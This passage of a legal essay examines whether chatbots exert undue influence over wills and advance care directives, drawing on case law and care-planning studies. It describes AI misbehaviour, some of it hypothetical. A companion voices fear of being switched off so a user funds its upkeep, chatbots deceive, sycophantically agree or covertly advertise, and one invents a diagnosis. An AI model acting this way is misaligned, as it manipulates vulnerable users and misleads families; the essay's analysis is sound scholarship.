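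*Rea* might have ended the same way under clause 15. The Court of Appeal thought undue influence no more likely than either of two innocent explanations. The judges gave no figures, but if all three were equally likely, *p* was about 33%, and Rita would have won even with the burden on her. But the trial judge had also held it against Rita that she did not truthfully explain how the will came about, which would have been a greater risk to her case if she had needed to prove her innocence.

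Exact ties are rare, and judges prefer to decide on the whole of the evidence when they can. Missing evidence is a more common problem. When nobody can say what happened, there is hardly any basis for estimating *p*, and the party with the burden loses. Shifting the burden therefore works best against someone who knows what happened and would rather not tell the court. The Law Commission relies on this reasoning when it says the burden should fall on the person best able to say how the will was made. In nearly all the older cases, that person was also the main beneficiary and was defending the will.

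With a chatbot, the people defending the will may not be the ones who hold the evidence. Suppose the widow's house goes to the neighbours who turned up. They are the proponents of the will, but they have never heard of her chatbot. The provider may hold a record of every conversation, but it is not a party to the case and has nothing at stake. If the record has gone and the burden is on the sons contesting the will, the sons lose. If a court shifts the burden, the neighbours lose their inheritance because they cannot explain conversations they knew nothing about. Neither outcome puts pressure on the provider, which could have kept the record.

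Shifting the burden of proof to the will's proponent makes more sense when the proponent also holds the evidence. That would be true if the will benefited the chatbot's provider, and largely true if a nephew had set up the chatbot, written its instructions and inherited the house. In other cases, a presumption against the will would need a separate rule about who must keep and produce the conversation records.

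### Settlements, families and unconventional heirs

Few undue influence cases reach a verdict, so these rules rarely decide one. Two American law professors, David Horton and Reid Kress Weisbord, searched nearly 7,000 probate and trust matters in San Francisco and neighbouring Alameda County and found 175 that involved undue influence. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports from a 2023 draft of their study that only nine of the 175 went to a verdict and that the challenger won one of those.

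In the settlements Horton and Weisbord studied, challengers who relied on traditional undue influence received an average of 31.5% of what they would have received after a complete victory. Those who also used California's newer tools received an average of 51.9%. The rules therefore seem to matter mostly because they give challengers bargaining power. A provider or beneficiary who expects to carry the burden of proof has a reason to settle early.

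The twenty-point gap does not isolate the effect of the presumptions. The newer tools also include double damages, payment of lawyers' fees and claims for elder abuse, and people with stronger cases may have been more likely to use them.

The same data are relevant to an old criticism of the undue influence doctrine, that it protects families more than testators. Spivack summarises the main critics. Melanie Leslie argued that courts uphold wills that conform to social norms and strike down those that do not. Ray Madoff argued that the doctrine exists to keep wealth in families. Jeffrey Sherman wrote about its effect on gay testators. The standard example is *Kaufmann*, in which Weiss was Robert Kaufmann's companion as well as his adviser and had lived with him for years.

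Spivack would abolish the doctrine. She holds this view even in the Lakatosh case, because the law did nothing for Rose while Jacobs was taking her money and eventually benefited relatives who had left her alone. This is a fair complaint about remedies that arrive after death, but a less persuasive reason to let Jacobs keep the estate. Rose had called him an "angel of mercy", but he had used the power of attorney to move more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend whom Rose did not know.

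Horton and Weisbord found no sign of the bias. Challengers from the testator's family did no better than other challengers. In four cases where the accused was a spouse, the challengers said the marriage was a sham, and some of these spouses may have fared worse than unrelated people would have. Jotwell's reviewer treats the results as statistical disproof of the family-protection theory. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from 175 disputes in two counties around San Francisco, where judges and juries are probably unusually relaxed about unmarried partners. The study also could not include people who gave up an inheritance when relatives threatened to sue. Still, it is better evidence about current practice than a few notorious appeals, several of them decades old.

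Chatbot conversations could give the old bias a new way to affect will disputes. Relatives who dislike a will that favours a boyfriend, a carer or a friend from church may find months of these conversations on the dead person's phone, and the Restatement's factors would let them present the conversations as evidence of secrecy and a change of attitude. Some relatives will be right, but others will have found only that a lonely person talked to a machine about a decision they had already made. The people most likely to confide in a machine may also be those whose families disapproved of them.

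## Whose influence it is when an AI does the persuading

Whoever bears the burden of proof, someone has to identify who exerted the influence. MacKenzie, Blum and Swanda, in *Influence*, quote the Restatement's explanation that the doctrine protects donors against "overreaching by a wrongdoer". In the Ontario case Banton v. Banton (1998), quoted in Alexi's *The meaning of undue influence*, the judge required influence by "some other person" so strong that the will expressed that person's wishes instead of the testator's. The Law Commission's proposal for England and Wales, as summarised by the law firm Kingsley Napley, also refers to "the person" and their relationship with the testator. A chatbot is not a legal person in any of these places, and it is hard to say what its own wishes about the testator's property would be.

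Suppose the widow who cut out her sons is 83 and changed her will after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged her anger at them. In the first version, a nephew wrote the chatbot's instructions and inherits her house. In the second, the change benefits the chatbot's provider, or a charity or funeral seller that pays the provider. In the third, the house goes to neighbours who have never heard of the chatbot, which simply agreed with her. The table gives the most likely answers for each version.

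| | Nephew inherits | Provider or partner gains | Neighbours inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible influencer | The nephew, through the chatbot | The provider, perhaps with its partner | The provider, if anyone |
| Presumption in a US state that follows comment f | Likely if she trusted him, arguable if she trusted only the chatbot | Arguable for a companion chatbot | Unlikely |
| Presumption in England and Wales | None for a will | None for a will, possible for a lifetime gift or purchase | None for a will |
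| Who would have to answer a presumption | The nephew | Whoever received the gift or made the sale | The neighbours |
| Main remedy | The court refuses to uphold the will | The court refuses to uphold the gift, or undoes the purchase | Probably none that changes the will |

### Influence for someone else's benefit

One person can exert the influence and another can gain from it. For lifetime gifts, the leading English authority is *Bridgeman v Green* (1755, reheard 1757). Henry Bridgeman's servant, George Green, had induced him to give away £5,000. Green received £2,600, his wife £400 and his brother £1,000, and a lawyer took the remaining £1,000 in trust for his own son.

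At the rehearing, Lord Wilmot accepted that nobody had shown that the wife or the brother influenced Bridgeman, but he ruled that they could not keep the money. He said the recipient must return a gift that came through a corrupt channel, "let the hand receiving it be ever so chaste". American judges adopted the idea. A North Carolina court repeated his words in a 1908 judgment (Caselaw Access Project). In *Ewing v. Clark* (CounselStack), an 1896 Minnesota case, the court called it immaterial that the person claiming the property had done nothing wrong.

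Without this rule, an influencer could put a gift beyond a court's reach by sending it to a spouse or child. The rule does not apply to someone who bought the property without notice of the influence, so that buyer can keep it.

This English rule does not carry over to wills. In Washington State, a challenger to a will can succeed if a third party exerted the influence on the beneficiary's behalf, according to the practice guide on vLex. Missouri's rule for trusts is stricter and requires the challenger to prove that the influencer received a direct benefit, according to vLex's *Section 6.51 Undue Influence*. Writing on contracts, Page took the opposite view in *Sec 445 By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted*, that the influencer did not need to gain anything personally. The disagreement hardly affects the nephew, who inherits, but it could decide the case if nobody behind the chatbot inherits.

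### The nephew's instructions

Many chatbots follow standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and the user may never see. Suppose the nephew installed the app on his aunt's tablet as a birthday present. He wrote in the instructions that her sons were planning to sell her house and move her into a care home, and that he was the only relative who cared. For months the chatbot included these claims in its replies.

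When a beneficiary uses a chatbot to persuade someone, the chatbot is his tool, much as a forged letter would be, and a court can call him the influencer without a theory of machine conduct. Richard Shulman, a Canadian geriatric psychiatrist, describes a similar use of people in All About Estates' *Undue Influence by “Unwitting Proxy”*. A beneficiary brings in a helper who gains nothing and has heard only the beneficiary's side of a family conflict. The helper sincerely believes they are being kind, and because they look independent, they seem to remove any presumption of undue influence. Shulman suggests treating such a helper as a suspicious factor. A chatbot could be a more dependable proxy than a person, because a human helper might meet the other side of the family and have second thoughts.

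The American presumption may not apply, because comment f requires a confidential relationship with the alleged wrongdoer, and the widow may have trusted the chatbot completely while hardly knowing her nephew. If she knew he had set it up for her, a court could treat her trust in it as partly trust in him. If she didn't know, her sons would have to argue that a man who secretly speaks through someone's confidant takes on the confidant's relationship with that person. That seems the better view, since otherwise his secrecy would protect him.

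The nephew's part in making the will would also be important. In *Rosenbaum v. Cahn*, an Arkansas Supreme Court case, the challengers relied on a rule that treats a beneficiary who "plans the will and causes it to be executed" like one who wrote it. Instructing the AI to suggest a new will and recommend a particular solicitor would come close to that, but instructing it to praise the nephew would not. In 2003, a Florida District Court of Appeal considered a will that Anava McCormick had made in September to replace one from March. Her brothers or niece may have "planted the seed" for the change, but the court held that the challenger also had to show that they had deprived her of her free will.

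In England and Wales, the sons would have to prove coercion to establish undue influence, so fraud is the more promising claim. Fraudulent calumny depends on the accuser's honesty, which is hard to judge in a language model but not in the nephew. If he invented the plan to sell the house, the court would examine his state of mind, and he put the lie in writing. But if he sincerely believed the story, he is in the same position as Rita in *Rea*, and the will probably stands. His concealment might still trouble a judge, because the widow thought she was confiding in something with no interest in her house. It is unclear whether deceiving her about that alone would amount to fraud.

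If the sons win, an earlier valid will takes effect. If there is none, the intestacy rules divide the estate among her relatives. Cancer Research UK's *Inheritance intrigues* describes Jones v Jones (2023), in which a grieving mother had left everything to one daughter in her first will. The English court set the will aside for undue influence, so she had died intestate.

This remedy does little to deter people like the nephew, who loses only an inheritance he was not entitled to. Arizona Attorney (2000) calls a similar scheme, also by a nephew, the "perfect crime" for that reason. American states have begun to add penalties. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, some have created new grounds for suing the influencer, a few allow punitive damages, and others bar anyone who financially exploited a vulnerable adult from inheriting.

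*Generated Wills and Responsible AI Use in Estate Law* (Peters, 2026) proposes that a will written wholly with AI should disclose this and include the prompt that produced it. This would help if the nephew had used AI to draft the will, but it would not expose him here, because a solicitor wrote the will and the nephew's instructions affected only the conversations that came before it.

### When the provider or a partner gains

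If the widow leaves money to the provider, the provider may have influenced her and is also the party defending the gift. A third party's payment to the provider is harder to detect. IET's *AI assistants could enable social manipulation on an industrial scale, researchers warn* reports a warning from University of Cambridge researchers that companies could use AI assistants to forecast and influence people's decisions, then sell those "intentions" to other businesses. The researchers' examples are cinema tickets and votes, but a user who asks how to leave something to charity reveals a more valuable intention than either.

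In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) examines advertising inside companion chats, including in apps that users already pay for. Figueroa argues that someone talking to what feels like a friend reasonably takes a recommendation as part of the friendship, so an undisclosed advertisement exploits trust the user gave for another purpose. Figueroa would prohibit undisclosed promotion in these chats and separate commercial from non-commercial conversation. Figueroa concedes that the economic harm from any single advertisement probably looks trivial and becomes serious only at scale. Wills are an exception, because one successful advertisement could change who inherits a house.

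Suppose an animal charity pays the provider to mention it whenever a user talks about legacies. The chatbot tells the widow that the charity finds homes for pets whose owners have died, and she leaves it a quarter of her estate. In England and Wales, one true and relevant sentence would fall far short of coercion. In a state that follows comment f, her sons could argue that she was in a confidential relationship with the provider through its chatbot, and that the secret payment was a suspicious circumstance. The charity would then have to answer for conversations it never saw, although it would know what it had paid for. In Washington State, a contract that paid the provider for each legacy would be good evidence that the provider acted on the charity's behalf.

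A funeral plan is different because the widow buys it while she is alive. English courts could then apply the wider doctrine of abused trust if the purchase calls for an explanation. A plan at the ordinary price probably doesn't, but one at three times that price might if she trusted the chatbot's advice about money. The seller would reply that it should be treated like an innocent buyer, since it promised a funeral in return and knew nothing of any influence. That reply is weak if the seller paid for the recommendation and knew that the app's users were lonely and attached to the app. If the court undid the contract, her estate could recover the price, but this would not affect her will.

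Disclosure would help in both examples. A widow who knows that the charity paid for its mention can discount the advice, and the provider loses the benefit of appearing disinterested. But a label covers only what advertisers pay for. A provider also earns money when users keep talking, and a widow who has fallen out with her sons may talk to her chatbot more.

### Leaving money to the chatbot

A user may want the companion itself to benefit. A chatbot cannot own property, so the usual method would be a trust, in which a trustee holds money and spends it as the terms require. Crawford (2026) explains in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that classical trust law requires identifiable beneficiaries who can go to court to enforce those terms. Modern American law already allows trusts for animals and for frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely allows one for the perpetual maintenance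 of an AI companion. Such a trust would probably fail in England and Wales, where the courts accept non-charitable trusts without human beneficiaries only in a few old categories, such as the care of a pet or a grave.

Crawford argues that the beneficiary requirement existed so that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustee. A companion cannot notice that the trustee has overpaid for its upkeep, let alone sue. The proposed remedies are stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits, and caps on how much money such a trust can tie up.

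These proposals deal with what happens after the trust exists, while undue influence concerns why the user created it. The two problems overlap because the provider would probably receive the maintenance fees. If the widow set up the trust after her companion had repeatedly told her it was afraid of being switched off, a court could reasonably treat the provider as the one who gained. The case would be weaker if she had read about such trusts in a newspaper and the companion had never raised the subject. Either way, the money might not achieve what she wanted, because a trust fund cannot keep a companion running if its provider shuts down. Figueroa mentions a "boyfriend app" in China that closed abruptly in 2023, distressing a group of women who used it.

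### When nobody gains

If the neighbours inherit, no person chose that result. The provider collected its subscription but received nothing under the will, so under a rule like Missouri's the sons' case would probably fail. Elsewhere, they would still have to identify who influenced their mother.

In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) consider this difficulty for the equitable doctrine of abused trust. They recognise that AI services can improve people's decisions by combining expertise with personal data, but worry that they could also exert undue influence. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to relationships between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

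That last premise suggests looking behind the system to whoever set its purposes. This approach directly identifies the nephew, and a provider that sold recommendations. It is less helpful when the chatbot only agreed, because nobody gave it a purpose concerning wills. The question has some history in Australian scholarship, including an earlier article in LexisNexis' *Journal of Equity Volume 14 Part 3* by Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead on the same doctrine and algorithmic contracts.

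In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay offer a way to connect a machine's conduct to a company. They argue that a legal finding of intent has never been a finding about someone's inner life. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said afterwards that he had been joking. The court held him to it because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would deny that an AI is a legal person, but they therefore treat whether its conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal rule as a separate question. If it does count, the responsibility falls on the humans and companies behind the AI.

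They propose five factors for deciding this. Applied to a companion that only agreed with the widow, they give a mixed result:

- Autonomy and initiative: the chatbot chose its own words, but she raised the subject of her sons and it followed her lead.
- Goal persistence: it had no goal about her will, although it may have had one about keeping her in conversation.
- Inducement of reliance: this factor is strong if the provider designed the companion to seem caring and to remember her.
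- Opacity: nobody can fully reconstruct why the model gave each reply, which Gervais and Nay consider a reason to demand less proof of specific human intent.
- Deployment context: a companion marketed to isolated old people operates among vulnerable users, so the threshold should be lower.

Gervais and Nay support the second factor with an experiment in which AI agents kept to their objective through a series of failures in all fifty trials. The result is relevant to the nephew's chatbot, which had something like an assignment. It is weak evidence about a chatbot that had no objective for the will, and a court might reasonably hesitate to find that such a chatbot intended to change the will.

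*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to judge an AI program's actions without looking for its actual intentions. The law can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed it met an objective standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should owe a lower duty because they replaced a human agent with an AI. If the AI does a fiduciary's job, for example, the company using it must meet a fiduciary's standard.

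This could fill the gap in the law of fraud. When a model misinforms someone, as it did the man in Leeds about his partner's inheritance, a court could ask whether the provider had taken reasonable care to prevent such errors, rather than whether the model knew that it was misinforming him. Ayres and Balkin recommend this standard for models that invent crimes and attribute them to real people, but they are writing about who should pay compensation. If a court used it to cancel a will, whoever inherits under that will would bear the loss. That is conceivable, since Green's wife lost her £400 without having done anything wrong, but English law has never gone so far with wills.

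A rule that the chatbot must do no worse than a human does not help the widow's sons, because a friend could lawfully have done what the chatbot did. They would need to show that the provider had taken on a special role, as in Marks's proposal for AI fiduciaries.

Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law excuses some harmful human conduct when the person meant no harm, because strict rules would discourage people from speaking freely. A program has no such freedom to protect. This is a fair reason to treat a provider more strictly than a sincere speaker like Rita. But the freedom at stake in a will is mainly the testator's, whether a person or a program did the persuading.

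These theories all help identify who is responsible for the chatbot's conduct. Under the English test for wills, and in the many American states that also allow persuasion, the sons would still have to show that the conduct overpowered her. Their evidence is a long series of sympathetic replies. They might also point to what the chatbot left out, such as any suggestion that she ring them. The New York court in Tyler v. Gardner, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, listed among the signs of undue influence a woman's failure to tell the testator's son and grandson that the testator was dying. But that woman was the principal beneficiary and had kept constant watch over the testator.

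Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a similar gap outside the law of wills. Researchers tested UK law against four imagined cases and found significant gaps in all four. In one case, a companion chatbot gradually reflected and reinforced a user's political views until the user became more intolerant.

### Product liability and its limits

If the sons' complaint is about how the provider built the companion, they could sue over its design. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, proposes using American product liability law, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective design or a failure to warn. A companion designed to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could count as defective, and a company that knows its companions harm vulnerable users should at least warn them. Gordon-Tapiero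 expects courts to work out the standards case by case, while people keep the benefits of companionship. Several companies added safety features after being sued, but BFHU's *Addictive by Design* (2026), a summary of this research, describes voluntary measures as often inadequate without binding law.

The main test so far is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge let claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. Gervais and Nay read the ruling as finding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, so no final ruling on the merits resolved it.

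Product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and damage to property, and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has the same focus. The sons' loss is of a different kind, because the widow was not physically hurt and they had no right to the house while she was alive. They would also have to prove that she would have kept the old will if the chatbot had been less agreeable, and the short experiments on sycophancy would be weak evidence of that.

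An American claim for interference with an inheritance fits the loss better. The Restatement of Torts, as quoted in Arizona Attorney, covers a person who intentionally prevents someone from receiving an inheritance "by fraud, duress or other tortious means". Not every state accepts this claim, and it again requires intent. The nephew clearly had that intent. To succeed against a provider, the sons would need a court to adopt something like Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends its foreseeable consequences. The court would also have to accept that disinheriting children is a foreseeable consequence of a chatbot that agrees with its users.

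Even a successful claim would leave the will unchanged. The provider would pay the sons, and the neighbours would keep the house. In some ways this is fairer than cancelling the will, because it puts the cost on the company that designed the chatbot and respects the widow's stated choice. But it would be odd for a court to compensate two men because their mother freely decided to leave them nothing. A product liability claim is stronger when the user is still alive and the claim concerns harm to her own health, such as a dependence that has made her ill. A settlement or judgment in such a case could lead the provider to change the design before other users make their wills.

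## Care directives and AI care-planning tools

A court may have only hours to settle a dispute about life support, so lawmakers rely more on prevention for care directives than for wills. They set rules in advance about who may take part when a patient makes a directive.

### How people make a directive

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states, sets different requirements for a care directive's treatment instructions and its appointment of a health-care agent, who decides once the patient cannot. Instructions need no formalities and can be spoken. To appoint an agent, the patient must sign a document in front of one adult witness, who must reasonably believe that the patient is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. The witness can attend by video or, with an identity check, by telephone, but cannot be the agent or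 the agent's spouse or partner.

The two parts also require different kinds of understanding. A woman who cannot understand the risks of a ventilator may still know that she wants her daughter to decide for her, and the act would let her appoint the daughter.

Delaware adopted the act in September 2024, according to Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025). The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care* (2026) proposed updating that state's older law. According to WillMaker's *Making it legal*, many other states require two witnesses to confirm in writing that the person seemed to be of sound mind and that nobody influenced the decision. Many also bar spouses, close relatives or heirs from witnessing.

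In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment to be written, signed and witnessed, and to state that it applies even if life is at risk. The Act does not restrict who the witness may be. If someone appoints a decision-maker through a lasting power of attorney instead, an independent person must certify that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to obtain it.

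The model act requires few formalities for instructions, which could cause trouble once people confide in chatbots. It defines an instruction as any direction, recorded or not, that indicates a person's wishes about care, and a newer instruction overrides an older one where they conflict. Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he never wants a feeding tube, although his signed directive accepts one. A relative who finds the conversation could argue that he changed his instructions. The better answer is probably that he was thinking aloud, not giving a direction, but the act has no test to distinguish the two.

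### Why care-home staff cannot take part

Under the model act, the owners, employees and contractors of a nursing home cannot witness a resident's appointment of an agent. They also cannot be the agent unless they are the resident's relative or live-in partner, or a descendant of that partner. The Uniform Law Commission explains that very vulnerable people come to depend on the home and its staff for their needs, so the agent should be independent of the home. It says it does not regard the people it excludes as suspicious, and that many form caring bonds with residents.

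This rule applies the idea of undue influence in advance. With a will, a challenger in a state that follows comment f of the Restatement must prove a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances. Under this rule, dependence alone is enough. Nobody has to show that a particular nurse abused it, and the nurse cannot rebut the rule by proving good intentions.

Some laws also bar clinicians from serving as a patient's agent. California excludes the patient's supervising health-care provider and employees of the institution where the patient is receiving care, with exceptions that include relatives. Ontario excludes anyone paid to provide the person with health care, unless they are family. One concern is the patient's dependence on the clinician. Another is that a doctor who was also the agent would be consenting to their own proposals.

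All these rules apply to people, so a care home that is barred from supplying the witness or the agent can still supply a tablet with a chatbot that takes residents through the questions. The witness, who arrives at the end, sees the resident sign willingly but does not see the conversation with the chatbot. In England and Wales, a care home's staff cannot certify a resident's lasting power of attorney, but the rule does not restrict who chooses the software.

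Under the model act, a person who coerces or fraudulently induces someone to make or cancel a directive also owes damages, for which the draft suggests a minimum of $25,000. "Person" includes a business, so a provider could be liable. However, the Uniform Law Commission left out undue influence because it considered the concept subjective, citing Spivack's criticism that people use it to attack unconventional relationships and choices. It added that coercion and fraud cover much of the same behaviour.

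The phrase "undue influence" does appear in an optional part of the act, on mental health directives that patients cannot revoke during a crisis. These directives need two witnesses who are physically present and who state that, to the best of their knowledge, there was no coercion or undue influence. The drafters were evidently willing to use the concept where a patient gives up the right to change their mind.

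### What a pre-ticked box can do

Coercion and fraud do not cover the layout of a form, though they may cover much of what a bullying relative does. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested how much layout matters when patients complete real, legally valid directives. The patients were at least 50 and had incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer.

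The researchers randomly assigned 132 of them to three versions of one form. In one version, the option that put comfort ahead of longer life was already marked with an X, as were refusals of treatments such as a feeding tube. In another, life extension and acceptance of those treatments were marked. The third had nothing marked. All three offered the same options, and patients could reject a marked one by crossing it out and initialling another.

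Halpern's group later ran a larger trial at 20 clinics, reported in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020). The table shows how many patients chose comfort care in each trial. In the rows for all patients, anyone who never returned a form is counted as not having chosen comfort care, so these rows probably understate the effect of the default.

| Patients counted | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
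|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: 94 who returned a directive | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013: all 131 analysed | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020: 264 who returned a directive | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020: all 492 analysed | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Among patients who returned a directive, changing which option was pre-marked with an X shifted the share choosing comfort-focused care by 34 percentage points in the first trial and 26 in the second. It also affected choices about specific treatments. In the first trial, 54% refused a feeding tube when refusal was pre-marked, compared with 26% when acceptance was. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar pattern among Chinese cancer patients, with 32.6% choosing comfort-focused care when it was pre-marked and 16.3% when nothing was.

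After the first trial, an investigator telephoned the patients, explained the trick, read their choices back and offered to change them. Two of the 95 who had returned directives reconsidered, but neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about these treatments and are content to be guided. The patients may instead have been unwilling to reopen a grim form they had just finished.

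The results do not fit the legal tests well. In Sir James Wilde's terms, an X on a form does not overpower anyone's volition, but it gives no reasons, so it does not convince their judgment either. It is also hard to say that the X replaced a patient's wish if the patient had no settled wish.

Halpern and colleagues conclude more positively that well-chosen defaults could help patients. They point out that a neutral form is hard to design. People tend to choose whatever comes first, and Five Wishes, a widely used American directive, lists life support first. Leaving the form blank also has consequences, since hospitals generally try to extend life unless told otherwise. *Ethics of default options for advance directives* quotes Halpern as wanting new approaches that take more account of patients' goals and values than the state forms, which focus on specific treatments.

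A chatbot that discusses those goals still has to mention one option first, and it can present an option as what most people choose. It can change the order and wording for each patient, so nobody can inspect them by asking for a blank copy, as they could with a printed form.

A long conversation may not protect patients by making them think harder. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomized trial in which seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate expressed much the same preferences as those who had to answer on instinct. If reflection does not change patients' choices but a pre-marked X does, a tool that encourages reflection may still steer them through the way it presents the options.

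The practical harm from a slanted form is uncertain. In the 2020 trial, the three groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, hospital and intensive care admissions, or the cost of inpatient care. Directives may have little influence on treatment, or the differences in choices may have been too small to measurably affect these outcomes. A directive can still determine an individual patient's treatment if doctors follow it.

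### What studies of AI tools have measured

If a mark on paper can change people's choices about their care, researchers who test an AI care-planning tool should check whether the tool changes them too. So far, most have asked whether people like using it.

*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website with three AI assistants, built with care-planning professionals in Taiwan. One assistant interviews users about their values, another answers medical questions from material that three doctors checked, and the third reviews the consequences of each decision. Twelve people rated the site's usability as excellent. In a separate comparison, 12 people used the site with and without the assistants. With the assistants, they explored their values more, knew more and felt more confident in their decisions, and 11 of the 12 preferred that version.

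These measure usability and how well prepared people felt. They do not show whether anyone was steered, because a person can feel more confident after working out their own view or after adopting someone else's. The review covers medical expenses and the burden on carers along with benefits and side effects. Patients need to know these things, but a patient who already fears being a burden may take a long discussion of expenses and carers' work as a reason to refuse treatment.

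A hospital staff member whom Hsu and colleagues interviewed while designing the site described a patient who said nothing in a consultation and chose every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards until it emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient then signed a new directive. The staff member described this as a success, and it may well have been. A lawyer could describe the same events as a family questioning a silent patient until the answer changed, and the outcome alone does not show which description is right.

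Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice assistant with 55 emergency patients, aged 74 on average. It asked five questions, such as what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. The assistant ran on the hospital's side, so conversations were not sent to an outside company, and its instructions prohibited any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Conversations lasted four and a half minutes on average. Forty-nine patients finished, and 46 found the system acceptable. Patients felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by their doctors (4.25 against 4.49 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance).

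In one conversation, the assistant broke its rules by inventing a diagnostic statement. Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* reports that the researchers had to stop that conversation. They traced the fault to how the software stored the earlier part of a conversation, and saw no more technical failures after correcting it. The study measured acceptability and feasibility, with no comparison group and no record of treatment choices before and after. Because the assistant mostly asks open questions, it has less room to steer patients than a tool that recommends treatments. This limit would also prevent it from correcting a patient who misunderstands resuscitation.

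ChatACP is designed for relatives of care-home residents, and Hong Kong researchers plan to test it with 60 of them. Wang and Chu describe the protocol in *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (2026). Relatives at three homes will receive ten days of illustrated messages, short videos and access to a chatbot built on DeepSeek-R1, followed by a call from a nurse if necessary. Relatives at three other homes will receive a leaflet. The researchers enrol only people who have barely discussed care planning with the resident, and they expect to publish results in September 2028.

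This project openly aims to change minds. The protocol says that relatives avoid the subject because they believe aggressive treatment is best, and that they need help to "alter their perspective". That may be a good aim, since it could give a resident a first chance to talk about dying. But the trial will measure readiness, engagement and completed paperwork, not which treatments anyone chooses, so a shift towards refusing treatment would go unnoticed unless someone looked for it in the interviews or chat records.

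The influence would also reach residents through someone they trust. A daughter who has spent ten days with the chatbot could be the unwitting proxy Richard Shulman describes, a sincere helper who has heard only one side. Under the protocol, research assistants will read every conversation daily and a nurse will correct any wrong answers, a safeguard few commercial products could match.

*What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026) reports how 203 American adults, 75 of them with life-limiting illnesses, felt about chatbots in care planning. They were open to using one for information and paperwork but strongly preferred a human for personal or emotional conversations. They were more comfortable with chatbots that were transparent, used text and worked alongside health-care providers. The study did not measure whether chatbots steer people's choices.

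### The study that found steering by accident

The best evidence of steering comes from a study designed for another purpose. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built ACPAgent, which runs on GPT-4o, and asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train it to speak for them. Participants first told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five stages of a worsening illness. At each stage, they decided whether they wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, before seeing what the agent recommended and why.

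The study, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. That figure may overstate how well the agent had learned their wishes, because its recommendation matched the choice they had made beforehand in only 56 cases, or 74.7%. In nine others, participants had chosen the opposite and then said that the agent's answer agreed with theirs.

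In 19 cases the agent contradicted the participant, and in nearly half of these the participant sided with the agent. Sim and colleagues call this unexpected and recognise that influence ran in both directions. One woman said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant thought the agent had been training them, not the other way round.

Nine cases among 15 well-educated volunteers are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital. Any prompt might have given some people second thoughts, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without the agent. Some people may also have agreed with the reasoning more than with the decision. Still, people appeared to change sides on resuscitation decisions after reading a single explanation from a system that had not been instructed to persuade them.

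In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended CPR to someone who had declined it, so it was not simply pushing people to refuse treatment. A larger study would be needed to tell whether participants were more likely to follow the agent when it recommended CPR.

### Appointing an AI as agent

Some participants wanted ACPAgent to do more than advise. One said she would trust it over a doctor, whom she expected to perform CPR regardless of her wishes, and perhaps over relatives determined to keep her alive. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, discusses "roboagents", chatbots with authority to make medical decisions after a patient loses capacity. It describes two possible kinds, a personal AI companion and a chatbot with no training on the patient's values, and calls for legal clarity about both.

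Present law mostly rules out AI proxies. An agent under the model act must be an adult or an emancipated minor, and in England and Wales only an adult human being can hold a lasting power of attorney for health. Where these rules apply, the answer to Huntington's question about naming an AI companion as a proxy is no. But the model act also lets people say how others should make decisions about their care, so a patient might get close to the same result through an instruction. A woman could appoint her sister and instruct her to ask the chatbot first. The sister would hold the legal authority, but under stress she might simply do what the chatbot recommended.

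The case for roboagents starts from the weaknesses of human agents. Sim and colleagues cite research in which proxies misstated patients' wishes about a third of the time, and six of their 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted with the role. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he told the doctor the wrong thing in the panic of her last hours.

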